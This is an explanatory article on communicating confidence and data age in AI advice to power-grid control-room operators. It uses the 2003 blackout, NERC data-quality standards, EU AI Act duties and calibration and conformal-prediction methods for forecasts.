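# Communicating uncertainty and data freshness in AI advice to control-room operators

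## What control-room operators do and where AI advice enters

Control-room operators run power grids, pipelines and large plants. They watch measurements from the field and decide when to intervene. AI systems now give some operators forecasts, warnings and recommended actions, together known as AI advice, and the operators decide what to do with it. Good and bad advice can look identical. For example, a forecast of 900 megawatts (MW) looks the same whether the model is nearly always right or right half the time, and whether its measurements are ten seconds or several hours old. Communicating uncertainty and data freshness means displaying how likely the advice is to be right (a confidence signal) and how much time has passed since instruments measured the inputs (the data age).

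The work is easiest to follow on a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity over long distances.

### A congested line

Every transmission line has a limit on the power it can carry. Current heats the conductor and makes it sag, and a line that sags far enough can touch a tree. Protection equipment then disconnects the line, and the power it carried shifts immediately to other lines. Engineers call a line congested when its flow nears or reaches its limit.

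Operators relieve a congested line by changing something elsewhere in the system, because electricity divides itself among all the available paths and they cannot simply turn one line down. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020), written by staff at the French transmission operator RTE, lists the means available: switching connections to reroute the power, changing the output of some power stations, limiting consumption by a few percent, and using batteries. These allow a great many possible actions, only some of which will help in a given situation. Operators mostly search by hand, trying a candidate in a simulator and looking at the resulting flows, and they rely largely on experience. An operator who moves to a different part of the system may need months to learn it.

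Timing makes this harder. Switching is quick, but starting a power station can take hours, so an operator who expects trouble at six in the evening may have to act on a forecast at two in the afternoon. At RTE, planners' studies from the day before give a first idea of what to expect, and forecasts in five-minute steps cover the next few hours. Acting on a false warning costs money, but waiting for certainty can rule out slower remedies. Meanwhile, the operator also has to handle maintenance outages and coordinate with colleagues who act on the same interconnected grid.

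### From the substation to the screen

Instruments at a substation measure voltages, power flows and the position of each circuit breaker. A small computer on site collects the readings and sends them to the control centre, usually every few seconds. The supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system receives them there and carries commands back to the field.

Some meter readings are wrong, some arrive late, and parts of the grid have no instruments. A state estimator, software that combines the measurements with a model of the grid, therefore computes the grid's most likely present state. Power entering a substation equals the power leaving it, apart from small losses, so if four lines meet there and only three have working meters, the estimator can calculate the flow on the fourth. If all four meters work, the redundant measurement helps it detect a reading that conflicts with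 the rest. The estimator finds the grid state that best fits all the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate instruments.

Contingency analysis starts from that estimate. The software simulates the loss of one element, such as a line, transformer or generator, calculates the new flows, then restores the element and moves to the next. For example, two identical parallel lines may each be within limits at 60% of capacity, but if one fails and all its power moves to the other, the remaining line will be at 120%. Operators try to keep the grid in a state where no single failure would cause such an overload, so much of their work addresses problems that exist only in the simulation.

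An AI tool can take inputs from any point in this chain and from weather services, and it inherits any upstream delays and faults. If a meter stops updating, its last value can pass through SCADA into the state estimate, then into the contingency results, and finally into the advice. The advice then carries the time the last program ran, which may be a few seconds ago, even though the data age, measured from the moment of measurement, may be an hour. Quality flags, which are codes attached to individual measurements, can warn of this if every program along the way passes them on.

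### AI advice in service, on trial and announced

Forecasting is the established use of AI at energy companies. *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, a Latitude Media article about California's grid operator, reports that most of the AI tools these companies had tried or deployed dealt with forecasts, such as demand or price forecasts. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, still names demand forecasting as a main use at utilities, alongside deciding which equipment to maintain first. Wind and solar forecasts also commonly use machine learning.

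ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two tools already in service at the Texas grid operator. One forecasts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other forecasts the consumption of large customers with flexible demand. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The main forecast averages seven machine-learning models, and a separate neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. The tools update every hour, so a user who opens the two-hour forecast just before an update sees a calculation nearly an hour old, though the five-minute steps make it look more recent.

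Recommended actions are much rarer. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, used at the Dutch-German transmission operator TenneT, as the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission control room. GridOptions gives operators evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a conventional recommender would offer one action to accept or reject. One co-author works at TenneT, so the claim that GridOptions was first comes partly from the company itself.

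Language-model assistants, which answer operators in text and often call other software or retrieve documents, were mostly on trial or at the research stage. In 2025 California ISO, the state's grid operator, worked with the software company OATI on Genie, which helps staff process requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. That July, Energy Central's *Under the hood of CAISO’s AI outage management pilot* reported that a full rollout would follow by December if the tool cut review times without harming reliability. California ISO's *2025 Year in Review* still describes Genie as a pilot. The task is a cautious choice because planned maintenance leaves staff time to catch a mistake that an operator might miss during a disturbance.

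Work on assistants for use during the shift was at an earlier stage. Kroposki (2025), in *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, presents eGridGPT, an experimental assistant for control-room operators developed at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government energy laboratory. One reason for building it is alarm triage, which means sorting alarms so that the urgent ones stand out, since even ordinary weather can set off a great many.

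Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another US government laboratory, has a simulated control room for such work and planned to begin operations there in May 2026 under a new grid programme (PNNL, 2026). In July it announced a partnership with Amazon Web Services to develop and evaluate AI tools for severe weather, rising demand and attacks on the grid (PNNL, 2026), but no utility's operators were using the tools yet. ERCOT lists language-model advice on emergencies, including when to cut off customers to save the rest of the grid, only as a potential use. In the same document, ERCOT warns that the models' probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications.

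Poor record-keeping is another obstacle. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. A utility that cannot establish afterwards which data went into a piece of advice will struggle to show an operator how old those data are when the advice appears.

### Three ways for advice to mislead

In this invented example, an AI tool estimates on a hot afternoon that a transmission line is carrying 960 MW, or 96% of its 1,000 MW limit, and advises that no action is needed. It shows 90% confidence beside the advice, meaning a 90% chance that the line is below its limit. On a crowded display, it is easy to confuse this figure with the line's loading. The operator can do nothing or order a power station to reduce its output, which costs money.

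The forecast may be uncertain even when the measurements are current and the conditions familiar. For example, clouds may be crossing nearby solar farms, and on similar afternoons the line has ended up carrying anywhere between 930 and 1,010 MW. Confidence figures are best suited to this case. A sound figure would fall to, say, 70%, giving the operator reason to prepare a remedy.

The input may also be unlike anything in the data used to train and test the model, which researchers call an out-of-distribution input. A new data centre near the line could produce one, since data centres can change their demand sharply within tens of milliseconds, according to PNNL. Extreme weather could too. Kroposki gives 57 gigawatts (GW) as a typical winter peak in Texas and 67 GW as an extreme one, and demand reached 69 GW in the storm of February 2021. A model fitted to ordinary winters would have had little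 or nothing comparable in its training data. It would still produce a number, and might well produce a high confidence figure too, because the method that generates the figure was also fitted to ordinary winters.

The input may also be old. Suppose the communication link from the line's meter fails at 14:00 and SCADA keeps the last value, 960 MW. By 14:20 the real flow has risen to 1,030 MW, or 103% of the limit, but the tool still shows 96% of the limit, no action needed, and 90% confidence.

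This can happen without any malfunction in the tool. It computes its confidence from the values it receives, and 960 MW is unremarkable for a hot afternoon. Unless developers also supply the time of measurement and design the tool to use it, the tool cannot distinguish a reading taken at 14:00 from one taken at 14:20. The developers probably checked the tool against archived records that paired each measurement with what the line was doing at that moment, so the 90% measures how often the tool is right when its inputs are current. When the link breaks, the inputs are no longer current, but the tool still reports 90%. A frozen value may even look reassuring, because readings also stay steady when the grid is calm.

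The state estimator might detect the frozen meter if nearby meters show a rise that it does not. Detection is less likely where instruments are sparse, or where a whole substation stops reporting at once and its old values are still consistent with one another.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) also separates such problems, listing distribution shift (the gap between present conditions and the training data), missing information and delayed observations as separate tests of a system's robustness. Operators benefit from this separation because the problems call for different responses, and a single combined figure could alert them to a problem without showing what to check. When the model's uncertainty is high, the operator has reason to keep a remedy ready. When the situation is unfamiliar to the model, it makes sense to set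 the model aside and run a physical simulation. When a measurement is old, the operator needs a second source, such as a phone call to the substation.

Software can also keep calculating from bad data without any sign of the fault in its output. When ERCOT analysed anomalies in its market prices, it found that most came from erroneous data fed into the software that dispatches power stations, and that some such problems could go undetected for over six months. These were market errors, and the inputs were wrong in various ways, not necessarily old.

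### Calibration and reliance

Whether operators should believe the 90% depends on the tool's calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. The tool is well calibrated at 90% if the line was below its limit on about nine in ten of the occasions when the tool displayed that figure. If the line was below its limit on only seven in ten, the tool is overconfident.

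Calibration is measured over many occasions, so an operator cannot tell from a well-calibrated 90% whether this afternoon will be the one in ten when the line exceeds its limit. It also holds only for the conditions in which it was measured, so a figure that was accurate on fresh data may be badly off on data twenty minutes old. Even a well-calibrated tool can be useless to the operator. If the line is below its limit on 90% of afternoons, a tool that displays 90% every day is perfectly calibrated but never helps anyone tell a safe afternoon from a dangerous one.

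A good confidence figure helps only if the operator acts on it correctly. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Suppose the AI advises leaving the line alone. If the line really is at 96%, following that advice is appropriate reliance, while paying a power station to cut its output anyway is under-reliance, the rejection of right advice. If the line is really at 103%, leaving it alone is over-reliance, the acceptance of wrong advice.

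Marot and colleagues count over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks to control rooms. They worry that staff who rely on persuasive recommendations will gradually lose their knowledge of the grid and lack it when the system fails. The harm from under-reliance is less visible. Operators ignore sound warnings and incur unnecessary costs.

An overall success rate can hide both over-reliance and under-reliance. If advice is right 19 times in 20, an operator who accepts everything does the right thing 95% of the time but catches none of the mistakes. A single case can also mislead, because an operator may reject advice for good reasons and then find that it was correct. Evaluators therefore need to judge reliance over many cases and count right and wrong advice separately. A display that only makes operators warier will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. In the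 invented example, an operator who generally distrusted the tool would phone the substation every afternoon, whereas showing "measured at 14:00" beside the 96% would prompt the call on the day the link failed.

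## What missing signals caused in 2003 and what the rules now require

On 14 August 2003, operators in an Ohio control room worked for nearly an hour and a half without alarms and did not know it. Later that afternoon, a blackout spread across the north-eastern United States and into Canada. *August 14th Blackout*, the final report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reconstructs the events almost minute by minute. The task force's *Interim Report* (2003) estimates that about 50 million people lived in the affected area, which included parts of eight US states and Ontario. Some places had no power for two days. People had trusted software that no longer showed the current state of the grid, though none of it was AI. North America's rules on showing data quality to operators grew partly out of these events.

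### Alarms that stopped without warning

FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its operators could not watch every line and breaker at once, so they relied on alarm software to alert them to anything that changed state or crossed a limit. Shortly after 14:14, that software stalled while processing an alarm. New data accumulated until its input buffers overflowed, and the operators received no more alarms.

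Most of the control system kept working, collecting valid measurements and sending them to neighbouring companies, so an operator who opened the right display could still have found the true state of a line. But the operators had no reason to check, because they took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was fine, and FirstEnergy had no alarm for the failure of the alarm system itself.

At 14:41 the server running the alarm software failed. Its programs moved automatically to a backup server, with the alarm program still stalled, and the backup failed at 14:54. Screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds sometimes took up to 59 seconds. Several paper charts on the control room wall showed stale data. They kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid measurement, and the investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

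Each server failure sent an automatic page to FirstEnergy's IT staff, who did not tell the operators. By 15:08 the IT staff had restarted the main server. The start-up checks showed every expected program running, so they believed they had fixed the fault. The alarm program was running but still frozen, and nobody asked the control room whether alarms were coming in.

### What the callers reported

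Three major lines into the Cleveland area failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. FirstEnergy's operators could have learned of the trouble from people who had been calling them since before the first failure.

American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility, called FirstEnergy at 14:32. AEP's equipment showed that the Star-South Canton line, which the two companies shared, had disconnected and reconnected five minutes earlier. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no sign of this. They discussed the call at 14:51 and worried that they had no record of the event, but did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19 with confirmation from the substation, and the FirstEnergy operator replied that there had been no alarms and so there was no problem.

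The calls came faster from 15:35. One power station reported voltage spikes, another FirstEnergy control centre asked whether something had happened, and the Perry nuclear plant reported a disturbance at its main transformer. The operators began to suspect trouble but thought it was on the local distribution network or somebody else's system. At 15:42 one of them told the IT staff that "nothing seems to be updating on the computers", which is the first evidence that anyone in the control room doubted the equipment.

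Some of the outside information was also wrong. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported that they had seen a tree touch a line, but they named the wrong line. FirstEnergy's display correctly showed power still flowing on the line they named. At 15:56 PJM, which coordinated the neighbouring grid, called to say that one of FirstEnergy's own lines appeared to be overloaded. FirstEnergy could not confirm it and still believed that AEP had lost something major.

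The operators ignored many warnings, but they had to choose between their screens and callers on the phone, and nothing on the screens gave them a reason to believe the callers. A notice that the alarm system had produced nothing since 14:14 would probably have changed how they weighed AEP's first call.

### The regional coordinator's missing analysis

The Midwest ISO (MISO) was FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, an organisation that monitors a wider region and warns the companies in it of trouble. MISO's tools were also failing, but for different reasons.

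MISO's state estimator normally ran automatically every five minutes. At about 12:15 its solution differed widely from the measurements because its model showed a line in service that had gone out. An analyst switched off the automatic runs to work on the problem, corrected the model, and obtained a good estimate at 13:00 and a contingency analysis at 13:07. The analyst then went to lunch without switching the automatic runs back on. MISO discovered this at about 14:40, when the last contingency analysis was more than an hour and a half old.

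When staff turned the automatic run back on, the estimator failed again. Another line, Stuart-Atlanta, had disconnected at 14:02, and the model still showed it in service too. By 15:09 an engineer suspected the line, but MISO's operator mistakenly said it was working. A phone call to PJM about twenty minutes later confirmed that it was out. Contingency analysis succeeded at 15:41, and both tools were back in full automatic operation at 16:04, about two minutes before the uncontrolled cascade began.

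The two interruptions show why a confidence signal cannot replace data age. At 12:15 the estimator produced a result with an obviously large error, and the analyst responded to the error. After 13:07 the latest result was good but getting older, so a confidence signal would have had no error to flag.

MISO had another tool that predicted whether losing one line would overload certain important ones. The tool kept running, but its model still included the Harding-Chamberlin line after that line failed at 15:05, so it predicted that losing the Hanna-Juniper line would cause no overload. Hanna-Juniper failed at 15:32, and the overload followed. Of that day's failures, this is the closest to the earlier example of AI advice computed seconds ago from an hour-old reading.

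MISO had received data about the Harding-Chamberlin failure as changes in the status of individual breakers, but its software had not yet been set up to translate open breakers into a lost line. Operators would have had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. MISO discovered the failure only when its staff reviewed the breaker log that evening.

### Trees, planning and training

The three lines failed because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall, not because of the data failures. Harding-Chamberlin was carrying only 44% of its rated load at the time. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force groups the blackout's causes under four headings: inadequate understanding of the system, inadequate awareness of its condition, inadequate tree trimming, and inadequate diagnostic support from the reliability coordinators.

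Some of these problems existed before any computer failed. At 13:31, with the alarms still working, FirstEnergy lost a 597 MW generating unit at its Eastlake plant. It did not run a contingency analysis afterwards and did not routinely run such studies. Its operators had no simulator training for emergencies. They kept separate handwritten logs, some sat across a hallway from each other, and they rarely passed on what callers had told them.

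Working alarms might not have prevented the blackout. With them, FirstEnergy would have known at 15:05 that the Harding-Chamberlin line had failed, and the rules of the time gave a company 30 minutes to make its grid secure against the next single failure. The Hanna-Juniper line failed 26 minutes after Harding-Chamberlin, so a response that met the rules could still have come too late for it, although the operators would have had more time to consider drastic measures. By around 15:46, the only thing that might have averted the blackout was cutting off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, which nobody tried and which may already have been too late.

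*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a separate technical report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), attributes the blackout to what people and organisations decided or failed to do, rather than to the failure of equipment such as the alarm processor. That is fair, and it applies to the missing signals too. People had built an alarm system that could stop without any alert, and IT staff knew about the server failures for most of an hour without telling the grid operators.

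### From a recommendation to two standards

The task force recommended that NERC evaluate and adopt better real-time tools for operators. NERC writes reliability standards for the North American grid, and they become mandatory in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. A rule about showing data quality came thirteen years after the blackout.

In its petition for FERC's approval, NERC (2016) describes how the rules developed. A NERC task force began studying tools in 2004 and reported in 2008. NERC started a standards project in 2009 but paused it in 2011 to work on other rules. That September, the loss of a single line led to a blackout affecting 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico. Inadequate awareness of the grid's condition again contributed, and NERC resumed the project in 2015.

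The project produced two NERC standards. TOP-010-1(i), *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, applies to transmission operators, which here means companies, and to balancing authorities, the organisations that keep generation and demand equal. IRO-018-1(i), *Reliability Coordinator Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities*, places nearly the same duties on reliability coordinators, the role MISO had in 2003.

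FERC approved the original versions in September 2016 but wanted NERC to raise the risk rating of the data-quality requirement for reliability coordinators from medium to high. NERC's *Revisions to the Violation Risk Factors* (2016) covers the equivalent requirements in both standards, and the "(i)" marks the revised versions. The last change in the version history of IRO-018-1(i) dates from December 2019, when NERC moved the explanatory notes into a separate document without changing the mandatory text or version number.

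### What the standards require

Each company must have a procedure for judging the quality of the real-time data it needs. The procedure must include criteria, a way to indicate quality to the operator, and steps for addressing poor data with the supplier when they affect the company's assessment of the grid. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives examples of what the criteria might catch: values outside a set range, values not updated within a set time, measured values overwritten by hand, and values otherwise marked as invalid or suspect. Colour codes or quality flags can show the operator the data's quality.

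Only one of these examples concerns data age, and it is optional. The standards set no maximum age for any measurement and do not require a display to show when a measurement was taken. A company could comply by colouring a value when its updates stop. This would catch a meter that stops sending data, but perhaps not an old value that a device keeps sending as if it were new.

Reliability coordinators and transmission operators must also have criteria for the quality of the analysis in their real-time assessments, and a way to indicate that quality. Possible criteria include how closely a result matches the measurements and whether the calculation converged, meaning its repeated steps settled on an answer. MISO's estimator would have failed both tests at different times that afternoon.

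IRO-018-1(i) requires that the quality of data be indicated to the system operator, but it does not specify who must see the quality of analysis. For transmission operators, NERC's notes use the term "operating personnel", which includes support staff as well as the people at the desk. This small difference in wording could matter, because a company might argue that showing a poor result to an engineer in another room is enough. In 2003 an analyst at MISO knew about the estimator's trouble at 12:15, and the problem was getting that knowledge to the people who needed it.

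**Alarm failure.** Every company the rules cover must have a monitor that notifies its operators when the alarm processor fails. NERC suggests a "heartbeat" or "watchdog", a program that repeatedly checks another program and warns if that program stops responding. The monitor must keep working when the alarm processor stalls.

This requirement addresses the FirstEnergy failure most directly, but whether it works depends on what the watchdog checks. FirstEnergy's restarted server passed a test of whether its programs were running, even though the alarms were still frozen. A watchdog built on the same test would have reported no fault. A better design would periodically send a test event through the alarm system and check that it produces an alarm.

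NERC requires reliability coordinators to keep evidence that they comply with its rules on analysis quality, but only for a rolling 30 days unless an investigation needs more. After that, there may be no record of how good an analysis looked to the operator on a given afternoon.

### Objections from the industry

Several large companies thought the standards were unnecessary. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2016) collects 38 sets of responses to the second draft, with the drafting team's replies.

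Southern Company argued that other standards already required coordinators to have adequate data, and that the new one would be administrative and add little to reliability. Southern and Ontario's grid operator said that NERC already checked these abilities when it certified an organisation. ISO New England said that the causes of the 2003 and 2011 blackouts had been dealt with, and that the draft set out how companies must do their work when a standard should set only what they must achieve. PJM complained that "quality" was ambiguous and subjective, and that companies would interpret it differently.

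The drafting team replied that certification shows an organisation has a capability at the start, while a standard obliges it to keep that capability. The history of FirstEnergy's control system supports this, because a certificate issued years earlier would have been little help when the alarm program stalled in 2003. The system entered service in 1995 and had its last major update in 1998, and staff told investigators that the alarm program had failed before.

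PJM's complaint is harder to dismiss. The team answered that companies must define their own criteria to suit their systems, and it pointed to the examples in the notes. A single limit for every measurement would make no sense, because a breaker position and an outdoor temperature go out of date at very different speeds. But PJM was right that two control rooms can then apply different limits to the same kind of reading, so a developer who sells an AI tool to both cannot assume that "good" means the same thing in each.

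The draft required companies to "resolve" data problems, but the team did agree to change this to "address" in the final text because the faulty meter may belong to someone else. An operator may therefore have to work with known bad data for some time, which makes it more important to display the problem clearly.

### Does AI advice count as analysis?

The standards do not mention AI. They apply to the analysis a company uses in its "Real-time Assessment", which NERC defines as using real-time data to evaluate present conditions and conditions after a possible failure. NERC's examples of such analysis are state estimation, contingency analysis, stability analysis and other studies used for the same purpose. The drafting team chose not to name particular tools, and the definition allows an outside service to provide the assessment.

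On a plain reading, whether the requirement covers a tool depends on how the company uses it. If a neural network replaces conventional contingency analysis in the assessment, its output counts as analysis and the company needs criteria for its quality. The earlier tool that estimates a line's loading and advises no action would also be covered if the company relied on it for the assessment. If operators consult it only as a second opinion, the company could reasonably say that it isn't covered. A day-ahead demand forecast would normally not be covered, nor would a language-model assistant that summarises procedures.

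Recommended actions are a difficult case because a tool that proposes rerouting power has usually evaluated the grid's condition first, but the proposal itself is about what to do next. A company might cover the evaluation but not the recommendation, so the operator would see a quality indication for the contingency results and none for the advice based on them.

Even for a tool that is clearly covered, the standards require much less than a calibrated confidence figure. A company chooses its own criteria, and the ones NERC suggests are suited to conventional calculations. A trained neural network, for example, usually produces its answer in one pass, so there is no convergence to check. The company could compare the answer with a physical simulation or later measurements, but the standards do not require it to work out how often the tool is right.

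The rule on input data requires that operators be able to see when a measurement is suspect, but not that the quality flag be passed with the measurement to every program that uses it. An operator could therefore see a reading marked as old on one screen and confident advice based on that reading on another.

### Guidance and law written for AI

NERC's November 2024 white paper on AI comes closer to what an operator needs by addressing two of the weaknesses in the mandatory standards, which include no measure of a model's uncertainty and no check for out-of-distribution inputs. It recommends confidence intervals with a model's output, warnings when an input is unfamiliar to the model, and deferral to people. But the white paper is guidance, so companies don't have to follow it.

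The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that state their accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, override it, and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

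These duties concern the system as a whole. A developer could state in the manual that a forecast is right 90% of the time without saying how reliable this afternoon's forecast is. The articles do not specifically require each piece of advice to show a confidence figure or the age of its inputs, although a supervisor could argue that nobody can properly interpret the advice without them. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply.

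It is also unclear how many control-room tools the Act will cover. AI used in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water is high-risk only if it is intended as a "safety component". The Act's introductory text describes these as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A developer can argue that an advisory tool does not directly protect anything, because the operator makes the decisions. The Act also exempts some systems that do not materially influence decisions.

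The same introductory text, however, gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example of a safety component, and monitoring does not require a system to act by itself. The definition in the Act also includes components whose failure endangers people or property. A price forecast seems safely outside this definition, but the case for excluding a tool that shows operators whether a line is about to exceed its limit is much weaker. Its makers would struggle to argue that it does not influence decisions, because customers buy it for that purpose.

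In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries issued joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. The agencies ask companies to understand the particular risks of AI, keep people responsible for decisions, and plan for safe operation when the AI fails. Like NERC's white paper, the guidance is voluntary.

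Older rules for pipelines and nuclear plants cover data quality but don't mention AI. US pipeline regulations require companies to check every month for safety-related SCADA points that are no longer being scanned, have had their alarms suppressed, or have held manually entered values for longer than the associated work required. A monthly check will find a value that someone forgot to restore after maintenance, but it is far too slow to catch a link that fails during a shift. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design review guidelines address the operator's problem more directly. For the most important plant variables, they recommend checking the data in real time and showing beside each value whether it is valid, invalid or not yet validated.

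## Producing a confidence figure that matches outcomes

The grid standards let a company use AI advice without measuring how often it is right. A developer who wants to show an accurate confidence figure, such as 90%, beside the advice has to compute the figure and then compare it with outcomes. This comparison works the same way for wind forecasts and language-model assistants.

### Comparing confidence with outcomes

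The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer groups past advice by the confidence displayed, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that was right, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|c_b - a_b|$$

N is the total number of cases, and n_b is the number in group b. For that group, c_b is the average confidence and a_b is the share of cases that were right.

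Suppose a tool displayed 90% confidence for 100 recommendations, of which 78 were right, and 70% for another 100, of which 69 were right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.12 and 0.01, and each group holds half the cases, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.065.

That average makes the tool look better than it is, because operators have most reason to act on advice marked 90%, and that figure is 12 percentage points too high. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since a tool that was right 90% of the time would get between 84 and 96 right in most batches of 100.

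The ECE also depends on how the developer groups the recommendations, a weakness that ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. If 80 recommendations in each hundred had been right, the ECE would be 0.10. Pooling all 200 into one group would reduce it to zero, because the average confidence and the success rate would both be 80%. The Brier score avoids this problem because it needs no groups. It counts right advice as 1 and wrong advice as 0, and averages the squared difference between that number and the displayed confidence. Lower scores are better. The original 200 recommendations score 0.20, compared with 0.25 for displaying 50% every time.

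*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that any constant confidence figure equal to the overall accuracy has an ECE of zero, so even the earlier tool that displayed 90% every afternoon would have an ECE of zero. Researchers use the AUROC to measure how well confidence figures separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The confidence figures for the 200 recommendations have an AUROC of only 0.56, so the operator learns very little from whether the tool displays 90% or 70%.

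Even perfect average calibration can hide poor performance in rare, stressed conditions. Suppose a tool displays 90% confidence on each of 1,000 days. It is right on 874 of 950 ordinary days (92%) but only 26 of 50 days of extreme heat (52%). Overall it is right 900 times out of 1,000, so the ECE is zero, even though its advice on hot days is barely better than a guess. Calculating the ECE separately for hot days would reveal the problem, but only roughly, because with 50 cases the margin of error on the 52% is about 14 points either way.

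If advice displayed with 90% confidence has been right 78% of the time, the simplest correction is to display 78% instead, which is called histogram binning. Temperature scaling divides the model's internal scores by a single number chosen to bring confidence into line with past outcomes. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists both among the standard corrections. Neither makes the tool better at telling right advice from wrong, and both depend on future cases resembling those used for the correction.

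### Ensembles and quantile forecasts

An ensemble is a set of models that forecast the same quantity. Suppose seven models forecast the flow on a line as 940, 950, 955, 960, 965, 970 and 980 MW. The ensemble's forecast is their average, 960 MW. Their spread, a standard deviation of about 12 MW, indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

The models must differ for their disagreement to be informative. In *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting*, Gangwar, Bains and Brahma (2026) trained each of their seven models on a different random resample of the data and varied some of the training settings by up to 10%. They needed 56 models to cover sunlight and wind speed at four lead times, and having to train so many is the main drawback. A company that already averages several models, as ERCOT does, can measure their disagreement with little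 extra work.

The spread between the seven models' forecasts still has to be converted into a probability, because a 12 MW spread does not mean that the error will be about 12 MW. The models were trained on much the same history, so they can all be wrong together. If that history includes no case of a large data centre switching on, the forecasts may be close to each other but all 80 MW too low when one does.

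Quantile forecasting trains a model to predict a level that the outcome will stay below with a chosen probability. To learn the 95% level, the training penalises each megawatt of underestimate 19 times as heavily as each megawatt of overestimate, which pushes the prediction up until only about one outcome in 20 exceeds it. The 5% and 95% levels together form a 90% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value nine times in ten. The method takes little computation because it needs only one model for each level, and the interval can widen on days that are harder to forecast. However, the method does not guarantee that the interval will contain 90% of outcomes.

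### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets the width of the interval from the forecaster's past errors. The developer takes, say, 99 past forecasts not used in training, calculates how far each was from the outcome, and sorts these errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 35 MW, the 90% interval around a forecast of 960 MW runs from 925 to 995 MW.

This works because the next forecast will add a 100th error. If the next case comes from the same conditions as the past ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, which would put the outcome inside the interval. This holds for any forecasting model and requires no assumption about how the errors are distributed, though a poor model will get a wide interval.

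With n past errors ranked from smallest to largest and an accepted miss rate α, the developer uses the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A 99% interval from 99 past errors therefore uses the largest one, and with fewer than 99, no finite interval can guarantee 99% coverage. Many companies will have too little history to give high-confidence intervals for rare conditions.

The simple version gives every forecast an interval of the same width, in calm weather and in storms. Developers can fix this by starting from a quantile forecast. Suppose the quantile interval is 930 to 990 MW. An outcome of 1,000 MW scores +10 because it lies 10 MW outside the interval, and 970 MW scores −20 because it lies 20 MW inside the nearer edge. The developer ranks past scores and chooses one as before. If the chosen score is +8, both edges move outwards by 8 MW. If it is negative, the interval shrinks.

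The method of Gangwar and colleagues corrects upper and lower errors separately. This is useful for a line near its limit, because a flow far below the forecast does no harm and only the upper edge of the forecast range matters.

Wider intervals can come much closer to their target. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (2026) describes an earlier study by Kath and Ziel, whose conformal intervals for electricity prices contained 89.5% to 90.3% of outcomes against a target of 90%. A competing method, which used several single-value forecasts as inputs to a quantile model, produced narrower intervals that contained only 80.9%. Conformal intervals can also be too cautious. In another study the paper cites, on prices in Singapore, they contained between 90.5% and 99.1% of outcomes, depending on the season.

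### Measured coverage at two wind farms

Somers (2026), in *The Cost of Coverage*, tested these methods on two British wind farms, Kelmarsh (6 turbines) and Penmanshiel (14 turbines). He compared six ways of producing a 90% interval, before and after a conformal correction. To imitate real operation, he allowed six hours for each weather forecast to arrive and used only outcomes already known at the time.

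The table gives the share of outcomes inside the day-ahead intervals at Penmanshiel for four of the forecasters. High wind means a forecast of at least 11 metres per second.

| Forecaster | All winds, uncorrected | All winds, corrected | High wind, corrected | High wind, corrected by wind group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile forecast | 78% | 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Ensemble trained on resampled data | 84% | 90% | 79% | 91% |
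| ARIMA, a classical statistical model | 92% | 90% | 65% | 88% |
| TabPFN, a pretrained AI model | 92% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The quantile and ensemble intervals were too narrow and had to be widened by roughly 10% to 25% at the two farms. TabPFN needed little correction. After the correction, all four methods matched the target overall, but ARIMA's intervals contained only 65% of outcomes in high winds. This didn't show in the average because the same intervals contained 97% of outcomes in low winds, which was above the target.

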